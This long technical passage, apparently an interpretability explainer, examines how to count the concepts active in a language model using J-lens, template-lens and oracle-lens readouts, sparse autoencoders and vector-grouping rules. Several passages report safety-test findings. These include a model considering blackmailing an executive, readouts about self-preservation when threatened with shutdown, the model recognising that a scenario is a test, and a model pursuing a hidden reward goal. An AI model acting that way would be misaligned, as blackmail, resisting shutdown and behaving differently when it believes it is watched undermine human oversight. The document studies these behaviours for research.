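Engels and colleagues found their circles with sparse autoencoders. The penalty on active features discourages an autoencoder from using two vectors for every point on a circle, so it tends to learn many vectors spread around the circle. They grouped decoder vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. They also developed two numerical tests. The first finds the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation of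 the axes, which is low for independent parts. The second considers only inputs where the feature is active and finds the largest share that any single projection places close to zero, which is high for parts that do not occur together. The weekday circle scored higher on the first test and lower on the second than typical groups, so it is more likely to be irreducible.

### The objection from reportability

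The critical essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects to the foundation of the method. It argues that the averaged Jacobian measures a disposition to report and that everything later in the paper depends on that measurement, so no further experiment or control within that framework can remove the dependence. It considers other descriptions of the J-space just as viable, such as an inner monologue or a fairly constant transformation of internal processing into output.

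The essay is about consciousness, but the objection also applies to counting concepts. By construction, a J-lens vector represents the effect of an activation on what the model goes on to write, so content that has no such effect on average gets no vector. Counting J-lens vectors alone cannot reveal how much of this content there is, and inferring "25 concepts are active" from "25 vectors are active" assumes that there is none.

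Anthropic's researchers regard the J-lens as an approximate and incomplete tool and accept that the model's workspace may contain more than the J-space. They also suggest why content that can be put into words might still be special. A language model acts only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary is convenient for exchanging information between its parts. If so, models that can also generate images might develop a visual component in their workspace. A dictionary of text tokens would be a poor test of this prediction because it would miss most visual content whether or not the prediction is true.

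The objection is therefore a good reason to use measurements that do not depend on the J-lens. The researchers did this by tracking the whole activation as they blended country names. To count concepts, one can enlarge the dictionary, let another model propose phrases, or examine the remainder with probes from a different source. Only the last fully addresses the objection, because the first two still rely on what the model might say.

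### The template lens

The template lens replaces tokens with whole words. The researchers made a list of about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear. The passages for one word vary in topic and style and never contain the word. The researchers then ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position of each one.

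An average of this kind reflects much that has nothing to do with the word, such as being at the end of a short passage. The researchers therefore subtract the average for the other words and correct for how much activations ordinarily vary in each direction:

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

Here μ(w) is the average for word w, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the ordinary variation. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the passages for "photosynthesis" shift the average by 2 in a direction with a variance of 100, and by 1 in a direction with a variance of 1. Without λ, the template's entries are 0.02 and 1. The smaller shift gets far more weight because it equals a full standard deviation, while the larger shift is only a fifth of one.

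Stein's lemma, which also connects the J-lens to the best linear readout, provides some justification for this formula. If x is an activation with a Gaussian distribution and g(x) is the probability that the next word is w, then

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average slope, much like the one used to compute a J-lens vector, and the right side points in the same direction as the template. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than one activation, so the two vectors will differ in practice.

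To test the lens, the researchers wrote 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts are one to four tokens long, and counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among the ten highest readouts. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success rate fell sharply for longer words, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. On the photosynthesis question, it ranked the full word near the top.

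The researchers then swapped concepts in 112 pairs, 53 with single tokens and 59 with longer words. Again, only the J-lens did worse on the longer words. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, it answered "Russian". Exchanging the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", and the reverse exchange worked on a question about Beethoven. Exchanging the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" had neither effect.

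The tests do not clearly show which lens is better on single tokens. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and modestly better at swaps in these tests, but the order was reversed on an older set of 50 prompts. With about 50 items, a success rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so small differences are weak evidence. The difference for longer words is better evidence, and it shows that the J-lens missed concepts the model represented and used.

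The template lens has several faults that matter for counting:

- Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, so a count may include words the model is about to write in place of intermediate concepts.
- At the last layer, when the next word was in the template vocabulary, it ranked among the top ten only 67 percent of the time.
- A small set of words ranks highly in many transcripts to which they have no apparent relevance. The researchers filter these words out, which they admit is not a principled solution.
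- The vocabulary is fixed in advance and expensive to extend. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. At 300 per word, the whole list takes 3.8 million.

Someone who adds templates to a J-lens dictionary should leave out words that already have a token. Otherwise, a word like "shark" would have two similar vectors, and the search may split one concept between them. The Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B and J-lenses for eight models, so outsiders can try such a count without building their own templates.

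### The oracle lens

Listing every phrase in advance is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion two-token phrases alone. The oracle lens therefore uses a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given activation. Anthropic's researchers built it for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet.

The first step is to train a reconstructor, which takes any phrase and returns an estimate of its template vector. The second is to train the oracle by reinforcement learning. The oracle receives an activation and proposes several phrases, the reconstructor turns them into vectors, and the reward depends on how much of the activation a sum of these vectors with nonnegative weights can reproduce. Reading an activation later requires sampling phrases from the oracle and fitting the weights again.

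The published examples use ten phrases of four tokens each. In one conversation, a user reports taking an overdose of acetaminophen and then asks for help with something else. At the start of that request, the phrases include "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!". In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, the J-lens shows only the fragment "black", while the oracle produces "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These phrases preserve some relations that a list of single words leaves out, such as who might blackmail whom.

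The researcher chooses the number of phrases, so that number is not a count of concepts. Also, most of the phrases are predictions of the text that follows. After "for k" in code, for instance, the oracle outputs the rest of the loop statement. Phrases that describe the situation appear mainly at periods, line breaks and the ends of messages.

A model that writes free text can also invent content. Natural-language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation and another rebuilds it from the description, carry this risk because the two models train together. The describing model can include ungrounded statements that the rebuilding model learns to use. In the oracle lens, the reconstructor can contribute only template vectors and stays fixed while the oracle trains. The researchers suspect that this reduces invention, but they have not measured the effect.

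After training, the oracle's phrases explain 31 percent of the whitened variance on average. This figure is not directly comparable to the 10 percent for the J-lens, because nearly everything about the two measurements differs.

| | J-lens | Oracle lens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Result | At most 10 percent at five workspace layers | 31 percent on average |
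| Variance | Ordinary, minus a random control | Whitened, with no control subtracted |
| Selection | Gradient pursuit | A model trained to increase the explained variance |
| Positions | Any | The assistant's turns |

Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance, which can greatly change the share of variance a dictionary explains. If activations have two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, a dictionary that reproduces only the second explains 1 of 101 units of variance, or about 1 percent. After whitening, both dimensions have a variance of 1, and the same dictionary explains 50 percent.

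The missing control also matters because there are so many possible phrases that some could match an activation by chance. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible four-token phrases. If each had an independent random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the best one would explain about 2.2 percent of an activation, and ten chosen one after another would explain about 20 percent. These figures overstate the problem, since related phrases have related vectors and the oracle cannot search through all of them, but 31 percent is still hard to interpret without a comparison. One useful comparison would fit the phrases proposed for one activation to an activation from a different text, which would show how much of the result comes from phrases that fit almost any activation.

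### Comparing two dictionaries

To find out whether words cover content that tokens miss, one has to fit both dictionaries to the same activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a measure for this. Let F and G be two dictionaries, and let d_F(x) be the distance from an activation x to the closest weighted sum of k vectors from F. The one-sided distance is

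D(F → G) = √(average over x of max(0, d_G(x) − d_F(x))²)

It includes only activations that G reproduces less well than F does. If it is zero, G reproduces every activation in the sample at least as well as F does. The two dictionaries need not share any vectors.

Suppose that F contains tokens and G contains words, and that three activations give these results:

| Activation | Distance with tokens | Distance with words |
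|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

Only C is worse with words than with tokens, by 2, so D(F → G) is √(4/3), or about 1.15. Only A is worse with tokens, by 1, so D(G → F) is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Each dictionary covers something that the other misses. The average distance is lower for tokens (4) than for words (4.33), but the averages don't show that words were better for A.

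To measure what word vectors add to a dictionary of token vectors, one would compare its fit with that of a dictionary containing both. Adding vectors can never worsen the best possible fit and will almost certainly improve it, even if the vectors are meaningless. The comparison therefore needs a third dictionary, with the same token vectors but random vectors in place of the word vectors. A rotated copy of the word vectors is a good choice because it keeps the overlaps between them. If the word vectors improve the fit clearly more than the rotated copy does, the token dictionary was missing content.

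The improvement expected by chance depends on how many vectors the dictionary already has. In 4,096 dimensions, adding 12,700 random vectors to 100,000 others barely raises the share that the best vector explains, from 0.562 to 0.568 percent. Adding them to a hand-picked list of 1,000 raises it from about 0.34 to 0.47 percent. Without a control, someone could easily mistake that increase for evidence that the list was missing content.

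Another complication is that a greedy search can do worse with a larger dictionary. Let a and b be perpendicular vectors for "shark" and "horse", and suppose that the activation is a + b. With k = 2, the search finds both and reproduces the activation exactly. Suppose the larger dictionary also contains a vector made of equal parts of a, b and an unrelated direction. Its reading is 1.15, higher than the reading of 1 for "shark" or "horse", so the search selects it first. Together with one of the animals, it explains only 75 percent of the activation. The one-sided distance from the small dictionary to the large one is then above zero. This would be impossible with an exact search, so calculating the distance is a useful check on the search.

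A few conventions also need to be set before the comparison. The paper defines the J-space with nonnegative weights, but its distance formula projects onto the full span of the selected vectors, which also allows negative weights. Either rule works if it is the same for both dictionaries. Dividing each distance by the length of the activation keeps a few very long activations from dominating the average. Because whitening affects how the templates are constructed, the comparison is worth running both with and without whitened activations.

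### What autoencoder features reveal about the remainder

A larger vocabulary still covers only content that has a name. Sparse autoencoders learn their vectors from activations without using words, so their features can show what kinds of content the J-lens leaves out.

Anthropic's researchers judged how closely each feature aligns with the J-space by the excess kurtosis, κ, of its scores on the J-lens vectors. To calculate κ, they expressed each score as a number of standard deviations from the mean, averaged the fourth powers of these numbers, and subtracted 3, the average for a Gaussian distribution. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme scores can raise κ a lot. If ten of 100,000 tokens score 21 standard deviations above the mean and the others look Gaussian, κ is about 19. The feature for numeric constraints and ranges has a κ of 20.9, higher than 99.9 percent of features.

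A feature must have a high κ to count as part of the workspace, but a high κ is not enough, because features that only trigger the next word are also concentrated on a few tokens. The researchers classify a feature as one of these if the actual next token is among its top ten tokens in more than 10 percent of its strongest activations. The earlier figure of at most about 15 percent of the dictionary excludes these features.

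Features with a low κ mostly track syntax and formatting. For example, the feature for the loop variable in countdown code and one for section headers in academic papers both have a κ of 0.3, and their top tokens are unrelated to their apparent meaning.

Some of the 85 percent of features with a low κ may represent concepts rather than bookkeeping. A feature for photosynthesis, for example, could have a low κ if it spreads over "phot", "plants", "leaf" and many other tokens. One way to separate the two cases would be to calculate κ again with the word templates. If a feature is diffuse over tokens but sharply peaked over words, its low κ comes from the token vocabulary. If it is diffuse over both, it may be bookkeeping, a relation or an abstract concept with no common name, and someone has to examine the texts on which it is active to find out which.

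Autoencoders are also an imperfect reference. The researchers warn that one feature may combine content inside and outside the J-space. An autoencoder's features also fail to reproduce part of each activation, and this error may contain further features. To check, one could train a second autoencoder on the errors and, as a control, another on random vectors with the same covariance. If the second autoencoder reconstructs held-out errors no better than the control reconstructs held-out random vectors, there is little sign of missed features. A better result would mean that the first autoencoder was also incomplete.

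### Testing the remainder with other probes

If a researcher suspects that a dictionary is missing particular content, testing for that content directly is more informative than using the dictionary. Anthropic's researchers used four probes, for verb tense, programming language, part of speech and capitalization. They removed the part of the verb-tense probe that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce. They also gave the model texts that lacked a property and told it to imagine that the texts had it, for example that a piece of JavaScript was Python.

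The instruction typically raised the J-lens reading for the property's name by several standard deviations, but it moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, even in categories where the property's name ranked low in the J-lens readout, as "past" did. The J-lens therefore detects that "Python" has become a topic, while the probe detects that the text is Python. A count of J-lens vectors would include Python when it is only a topic, and could miss it when the text is written in it.

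These probes are outside the J-space in the sense that 25 J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights do not reproduce them. This is a limited sense, because the J-lens vectors in the workspace layers together span nearly the whole space, so enough of them could reproduce almost any probe if negative weights were allowed. The result is more convincing if it also holds after removing 50 or 100 vectors, since any active vectors beyond the limit of 25 also end up in the remainder.

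To check whether a count has missed a suspected concept, one can subtract the active vectors from each activation and train a probe for the concept on the remainder. One should then test the probe on new texts and compare it with a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For cyclical concepts such as weekdays, the probe should have at least two dimensions. If the probe succeeds and the control does not, the remainder contains information about the concept. The model might not use this information, because probes can also detect information that plays no part in the computation.

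Free-text descriptions can suggest what to look for. In one comparison, an automated investigator used either J-lens readouts or descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder to check 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. A language model scored the results from 0 to 10. The two tools did about equally well on four transcripts, but the J-lens was clearly worse on the other two.

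In one of those transcripts, the model had read a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it answered 42. The investigator had to determine, among other things, whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal. The J-lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which are consistent with that claim but don't establish it. The investigator averaged 4.5 points on this transcript with the J-lens and 10.0 with the descriptions, probably because a bag of words can't state how an action relates to a goal.

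In the other transcript, a user writes in English and the model replies in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens at those positions. A missing vector is unlikely to be the cause, because "Russian" is a common word that very likely has its own token. Either the model represented the user's nationality in a form that the J-lens does not pick up, or the descriptions were wrong. The comparison cannot show which, because its correct answers came from the same kind of descriptions. Training a separate probe for the user's nationality would be a better test.

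### Why more explained variance gives no number of missing concepts

Suppose that adding 12,700 words to a token dictionary raises the explained variance from 10 to 15 percent, and that adding random vectors does not. Then the token dictionary was missing content. But the extra 5 percent could come from five concepts that explain 1 percent each, or from fifty that explain 0.1 percent each and are all below the detection floor.

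The count may fall when the dictionary improves. For example, an activation might consist only of the vector for "photosynthesis", while the dictionary lacks this vector but has four mutually perpendicular ones for "phot", "plant", "light" and "leaf", each with a cosine of 0.4 to the missing one. The search returns all four, and together they explain 4 × 0.4², or 64 percent, of the variance. After the researcher adds "photosynthesis", the search returns only that vector, which explains all of the variance, so the count falls from four to one.

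To estimate how missing concepts affect a count, researchers need cases where they know what is missing. The multi-hop prompts with single-token intermediates are suitable because the J-lens can recover "Mars" or "spider" when the dictionary has the vector. Researchers could remove that vector and its close variants, repeat the count, and record which vectors replace it and how much variance is left unexplained. Over many prompts, this would show whether a missing concept usually lowers the count by one, leaves it unchanged, or raises it because several related words replace the missing one. The result would apply most directly to concepts like the removed ones, and less to relations, circles or bookkeeping, which never had a vector.

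## When several vectors stand for one concept

A count can also be too high, because one idea in the model can activate many vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair. The J-lens readouts included signs that the model recognized the situation as a test, and the researchers found 28 tokens that expressed this, including "fake", "fak", "faker", "simulation", "simulator", "mock" and "Mock". Merging the tokens that share a root leaves 15 words, all expressing much the same idea. The tokens came from many positions in six versions of the test, so they were probably never all active at once, but a count over the whole test would return 28.

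The related words need not be synonyms. When the model silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the readout contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty", which makes six vectors for one approximate number. When it read that the executive planned to shut the assistant down, "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self" and "preservation" appeared. These words have different meanings but describe one situation. The researchers told an automated auditing agent that one idea can appear as many related words and that it should look for the whole family instead of one exact term.

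Sparse decomposition removes some of this redundancy. Suppose the vectors for "limit" and "Limit" have a cosine of 0.9, and the activation has a component exactly halfway between them. Either vector alone explains 95 percent of this component, and adding the other explains the remaining 5 percent. If the component makes up 2 percent of the activation, the second vector explains 0.1 percent of the activation. This is below the illustrative detection floor of 0.46 percent, so the count excludes it. For "leverage" and "scandal", which have a cosine of 0.3, the shares are 65 and 35 percent, or 1.3 and 0.7 percent of the activation, so both count. The occupancy of about 25 is therefore more likely to include several facets of one situation than several spellings of one word.

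### The word-list experiment

Occupancy counts vectors, so Anthropic's researchers also looked for a measure closer to the number of concepts. They gave the model lists of 80 words, applied the J-lens at each comma, and counted the list words that ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. After "shark", the readout may also contain "ocean" and "submarine", but these count only if they are on the list.

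When the list contained unrelated words drawn at random, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew, because words dropped out after a few more followed.

Lists from a single category gave a different result. When the researchers pooled four such families, nearly all 80 words were present within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After eight animals, for example, animal names dominated the readout whether or not they had appeared in the list. The researchers conclude that the model focuses on the shared category and represents it through the vectors of its members, rather than recalling the entries one by one.

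Unread words are therefore a useful control. Suppose the model has read ten animal names, and nine of them are present, as are 63 of the 70 names still to come. Both shares are 90 percent, so a word's presence doesn't show whether the model has read it. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar mistake in models' answers. Like people, models falsely "remember" words that were never shown but are related to ones that were. The study compares behaviour, so it cannot establish whether active category members cause these errors.

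The researchers then changed the category partway through. When colours followed eight animals, a single colour word was enough for colours to dominate the readout, and most of the animals disappeared. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each from one category, the category entered the readout at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within the first few words of the next block. Within a block, individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them. So old words disappear because a new category arrives, not just because more tokens have passed. A list of unrelated words may be the extreme case, since every word changes the subject.

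The researchers repeated the analysis at layer 79 alone. The contrast between related and unrelated lists remained, but the counts were lower, with only one or two unrelated words present at a time.

### How the rule shapes the numbers

The rule can count nearly 80 words only because it pools 14 layers, which have 350 places between them. Each layer has 25 places, so the 80 words must come from at least four layers, and no single activation contains them all under this rule. The paper's appendix describes the whole family as largely present at layer 79 too. At most 31 percent of the family fits within a cutoff of 25, so this description can be true only of the pattern, in which read and unread members appear alike.

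For unrelated words, the difference between six and one or two also comes from pooling. If layer 79 is typical and holds 1.5 list words on average, the 14 layers contain 21 appearances, so each of the six words appears at about 3.5 layers. Anthropic's researchers take the difference as a sign that the model increases its capacity by storing different concepts in different layers. However, the layers run one after another, and a word that ranks high at layer 50 and low at layer 79 may have been replaced by another, as the readout for 21 was replaced by 42 and then 49 in the arithmetic example. The figure of one or two is closer to what the model holds at one moment than six, which counts every word that appears at some stage of the processing.

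Chance explains almost none of the six. If ranks were random in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 0.3 of 80 words would reach the top 25 in at least one of 14 independent layers. Real ranks are not random, so the control words that never appear in the prompt are a better baseline. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* shows how badly a count can go wrong without them. With only the strongest readouts kept, the J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers, but the top-ranked token was one of the same nine filler tokens across all prompts. These tokens came from a few dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are always unusually large. A list of such words would seem to be present everywhere, but so would similar control words, which would reveal the error.

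### Is six a limit of the model or of the cutoff?

Anthropic's researchers varied the cutoff when counting the words already read near the end of the lists. The difference between related and unrelated lists does not depend on the cutoff. The number six is less certain, because a looser cutoff can only leave it unchanged or raise it.

How quickly the count rises would help settle the question. The following figures are invented, with the count for control words already subtracted.

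| Cutoff | Words present if the model keeps only a few | Words present if the cutoff hides many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 6 | 11 |
| 100 | 7 | 19 |
| 200 | 7 | 32 |

Both columns give a count of six at a cutoff of 25. In the middle column, the words that dropped out have fallen to ranks no better than chance, while in the right column many of them are just below the cutoff. Plotting a single word's rank as the list continues would also show this difference, because it would distinguish a fall from rank 10 to rank 40 from a fall to rank 40,000.

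The category lists show that the rule can return many more than six words, but they are weak evidence that it would do so for unrelated words. A single shift towards "animal" raises the readings of all 80 animals, whereas 80 unrelated words would each need a separate component, and each would compete for places with the associates of the others. If every list word brings in five associates, as "shark" did, 25 places hold about four list words, and if it brings in 15, they hold one or two. This crowding could produce the single-layer result even if the model represented more of the list.

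The model also has little need to keep the words, because the experiment doesn't require it to remember them and attention can retrieve "shark" from its original position if a later question requires it. The researchers make this point when they compare the model with human working memory, which has no such lossless store. An instruction to memorize the list might well change the count. The count of six therefore measures what remains readable while the model processes unrelated words, and the most it could hold may be higher.

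### Dehaene and Naccache's objection to 25

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a leading version of the global workspace theory the paper draws on, doubt that the model has 25 separate things in mind. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they compare the figure with human working memory, which they say most estimates put at three or four slots. They suspect that reading out tokens inflates the figure, because the tokens often repeat one another or name several facets of one object or scene. They think the true content is smaller and may be best understood as a single "state of mind".

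They wrote their first draft while Anthropic's researchers were still revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. They later added the list results as support. They describe these results as a small number of coherent ideas, one or two per layer and about six in total, that change abruptly with the topic.

The category lists support the charge of redundancy, because dozens of the active animal words express little more than "animals". The inference from six list words to six coherent ideas is less convincing, because the experiment counts only words on the list and would miss any other idea, including the idea that the text is a list. It also pools layers and covers only one unusual kind of text. The experiment doesn't show how many ideas the 25 vectors at an ordinary position express, which would require grouping those vectors. A single state of mind is even harder to reconcile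 with the experiment in which words for both citrus fruits and farm animals appeared at one token.

Anthropic's researchers also distinguish active vectors from concepts, so the disagreement with them is narrower than it may seem. Neither side offers a rule for converting between the number of active vectors and the number of concepts.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders do not use a vocabulary, but they can also divide one concept among several vectors, depending on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with no feature for punctuation in general. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this splitting often continues as the dictionary grows, and many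 of the added features are only more selective versions of existing ones.

In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate in some cases it should cover. *Tree SAE* describes a feature for female names that stops activating on "Lily" once another feature specializes in that name. Training can favour such gaps. Suppose two perpendicular unit vectors stand for "animal" and "shark", and a text about a shark activates both at strength 1. A dictionary with these two vectors reproduces the activation exactly with two weights of 1. If a unit vector halfway between the two replaces the "shark" vector, a single weight of 1.41 gives the same result. A penalty on the sum of the weights therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" feature is inactive for sharks.

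A passage with a comma, a period and a question mark shows how these effects change a count.

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per mark | Different features over the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1 | 1 |
| Comma, period, question mark | 1 | 3 |
| Punctuation and all three marks | 2 | 4 |
| Comma, and punctuation except commas | 1 | 2 |

Splitting alone triples the count over the passage but leaves the count at each position unchanged. A dictionary that has both the general and the specific feature gives a count of two at a comma, and absorption lowers it to one. So a larger autoencoder can give a higher or a lower count for the same text.

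*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why broad and narrow features rarely coexist. Training tends to keep two features stable if turning one off leaves the range of the other unchanged. "Shark" and "horse" can meet this condition, since "horse" may be strong or weak when "shark" is absent. Turning off "animal" always turns off "shark", so that pair fails the condition.

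The number of active members matters too. In *HiPACE* (2026), an autoencoder can represent a family such as apple, banana and pear either by one shared direction or by its members. (The paper calls the first outcome absorption, so its use of the word differs from that in *Tree SAE*.) Let λ be the penalty for each active feature, k the number of active members, and α the size of what is specific to each member. The shared direction costs one penalty and loses k details, for a total of λ + kα². Separate directions cost kλ and lose nothing. The two costs are equal at

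λ = α² k / (k − 1)

and above this value the shared direction is cheaper. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, the limit is 0.5 for two active fruits, 0.31 for five and 0.29 for seven. Two fruits would give a count of two and five a count of five, but seven would give a count of one. The calculation is idealized, and a J-lens has no such training penalty, but it shows how a count can fall while the list grows.

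There is only rough evidence of how common absorption is. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of many dictionaries in which average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. They caution that these rates depend on three thresholds the experimenters set by hand, with no estimate of false positives.

A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features are right. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. None of the 200 attempts recovered the full set, although the reconstructions were almost perfect, and none merged the features in the way theory predicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, concludes more generally that an autoencoder does not reveal a unique set of features.

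A J-lens has the same weakness, except that the tokenizer determines how finely the lens's vectors divide a category. If the vocabulary had single tokens for only eight of the 80 animals, the same model state could activate at most eight animal names.

### Three ways to merge vectors

To get from vectors to concepts, a researcher has to decide which vectors belong together. Each of the usual criteria has a characteristic weakness.

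| Criterion | Two vectors belong together if | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | They point in similar directions | It keeps "leverage" and "scandal" apart |
| Co-occurrence | They are usually active in the same activations | It merges different concepts from the same kind of text |
| Effect on outputs | Removing either one changes the outputs in the same way | The groups change with the task |

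**Cosine** takes the least compute of the criteria, because it requires only the dictionary. The result depends on how pairs are combined into groups. Take three vectors in a plane, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.77, but the outer two have only 0.17. With a threshold of 0.7, a rule that adds a vector if it is close to *any* member of a group returns one group, while a rule that requires it to be close to *every* member returns two. The first rule can form long chains, such as from "shark" to "ocean" to "ship" to "cargo".

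Cosines between J-lens vectors also reflect the layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) breaks the lens matrix down into modes. Mode i turns a push along an input direction vᵢ into an effect along an output direction uᵢ, multiplied by a strength σᵢ. The J-lens vector for a token q, whose unembedding vector is w_q, is then

j_q = σ₁(u₁·w_q)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w_q)v₂ + …

All tokens share the same modes and differ only in how they mix them, so their J-lens vectors are not independent. Suppose the unembedding vectors for "shark" and "horse" are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) along the output directions of three modes. Their cosine is 0.36. If the first mode has strength 3 and the others have strength 1, the J-lens vectors are (1.8, 0.8, 0) and (1.8, 0, 0.8), and their cosine is 0.84. A cosine threshold of 0.5 would merge the two words at this layer, but not at a layer where all modes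 are equally strong. In the early layers, where a few dimensions account for most of the variation among the vectors, the same threshold might merge much of the vocabulary.

Co-occurrence can connect words whose vectors point in different directions. Suppose that across 10,000 activations, "shark" is active in 100, "whale" in 80, and both in 60, which is half of the 120 activations where at least one is active. If they were independent, both would be active in fewer than one activation on average. But the grouping depends on the texts. In the four-block lists, animal words become active and inactive together, so "shark" and "horse" would form one group, whereas in lists of unrelated words either can appear without the other, so they would form two. The researcher should therefore measure co-occurrence on a broad sample of text, separate from the activations to be counted.

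**Effect on outputs** comes closest to capturing how the model uses the vectors, but takes the most computation to measure. One removes each vector in turn, records how the output probabilities change over many prompts, and groups the vectors whose removal has similar effects. The groups depend on the choice of prompts here too. For example, replacing "orange" with "lemon" doesn't change whether the model names a citrus fruit, but it does change the answer to a question about colour.

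Removing vectors one at a time can also miss redundant ones, because the rest of the group may make up for the loss. When Anthropic's researchers removed all 28 tokens for artificiality together, the share of responses in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. This shows that the group matters as a whole, but not that all 28 have the same effect, so a researcher treating them as one concept would also have to remove smaller subsets.

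One can also decompose the vectors themselves. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* mentions earlier work which found that a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents" can often approximate a single autoencoder feature. Counting active meta-latents would remove part of the overlap, but the count would also depend on the size chosen for the meta-latent dictionary.

### From 25 vectors to an effective number

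As an invented example, suppose that a model reads a news report about a shark near a beach and that a count returns 25 active vectors. (A real decomposition would probably leave out many of the spelling variants, but they make the grouping easy to follow.)

| Active vectors | Number |
|---|---|
| shark, sharks, Shark, SHARK, whale, whales, Whale, fish, fishes, Fish | 10 |
| beach, beaches, Beach, ocean, oceans, Ocean | 6 |
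| danger, dangerous, fear, afraid | 4 |
| rescue, rescued, lifeguard | 3 |
| news | 1 |
| summer | 1 |

Merging the vectors in each row gives six concepts. This treats "news" as equal to the ten vectors for sea animals, which may give too much weight to a group that is barely there. An effective number corrects for unequal sizes. If pᵢ is the share of vectors in group i, the most common version is the exponential of the entropy:

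N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Six groups of equal size give an effective number of six, and a single group gives one. Here the shares are 0.40, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.04. The entropy is 1.51, so the effective number is 4.5. Another common formula, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, weights large groups more heavily and gives 3.8.

Each group's share can also be based on the strength of its vectors instead of their number. If the first four groups each had 20 percent of the total strength and the last two had 10 percent each, the effective number would be 5.7. Using strength seems preferable when one group consists of many weak vectors, since a concept should not count for more just because the vocabulary has more words for it.

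The choice of formula matters less than how finely the researcher groups the vectors.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Concepts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 groups of 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Forms of one word, and close synonyms | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 10.0 |
| Related words, as above | 10, 6, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| The sea, the emergency, the background | 16, 7, 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
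| A shark scare at a beach | 25 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a reasonable description of the same 25 vectors. Someone who wants to show that the model has a rich inner life can stop grouping at 11 concepts, while someone who agrees with Dehaene and Naccache about a single state of mind can continue until there is one. The group sizes are invented, so the six concepts in the middle row are unrelated to the six unrelated words in the list experiment.

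A researcher can limit this freedom by fixing the grouping rule before looking at the activations and reporting the count at several thresholds. If the count stays near six over a wide range of thresholds, the groups are probably well separated, but if it falls steadily from 25 to one, there is no natural point at which to stop merging vectors.

The rule also needs testing on cases where the answer is known. It should return close to 25 groups for 25 vectors drawn at random from the dictionary. For the readout from a model told to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, it should put "orange" and "lemon" in one group and the animals in another. A threshold that merges the fruits with the animals is too loose, and one that separates "orange" from "lemon" is too strict for counting the topics in the instruction, though it may be right for a question about the fruit's colour.
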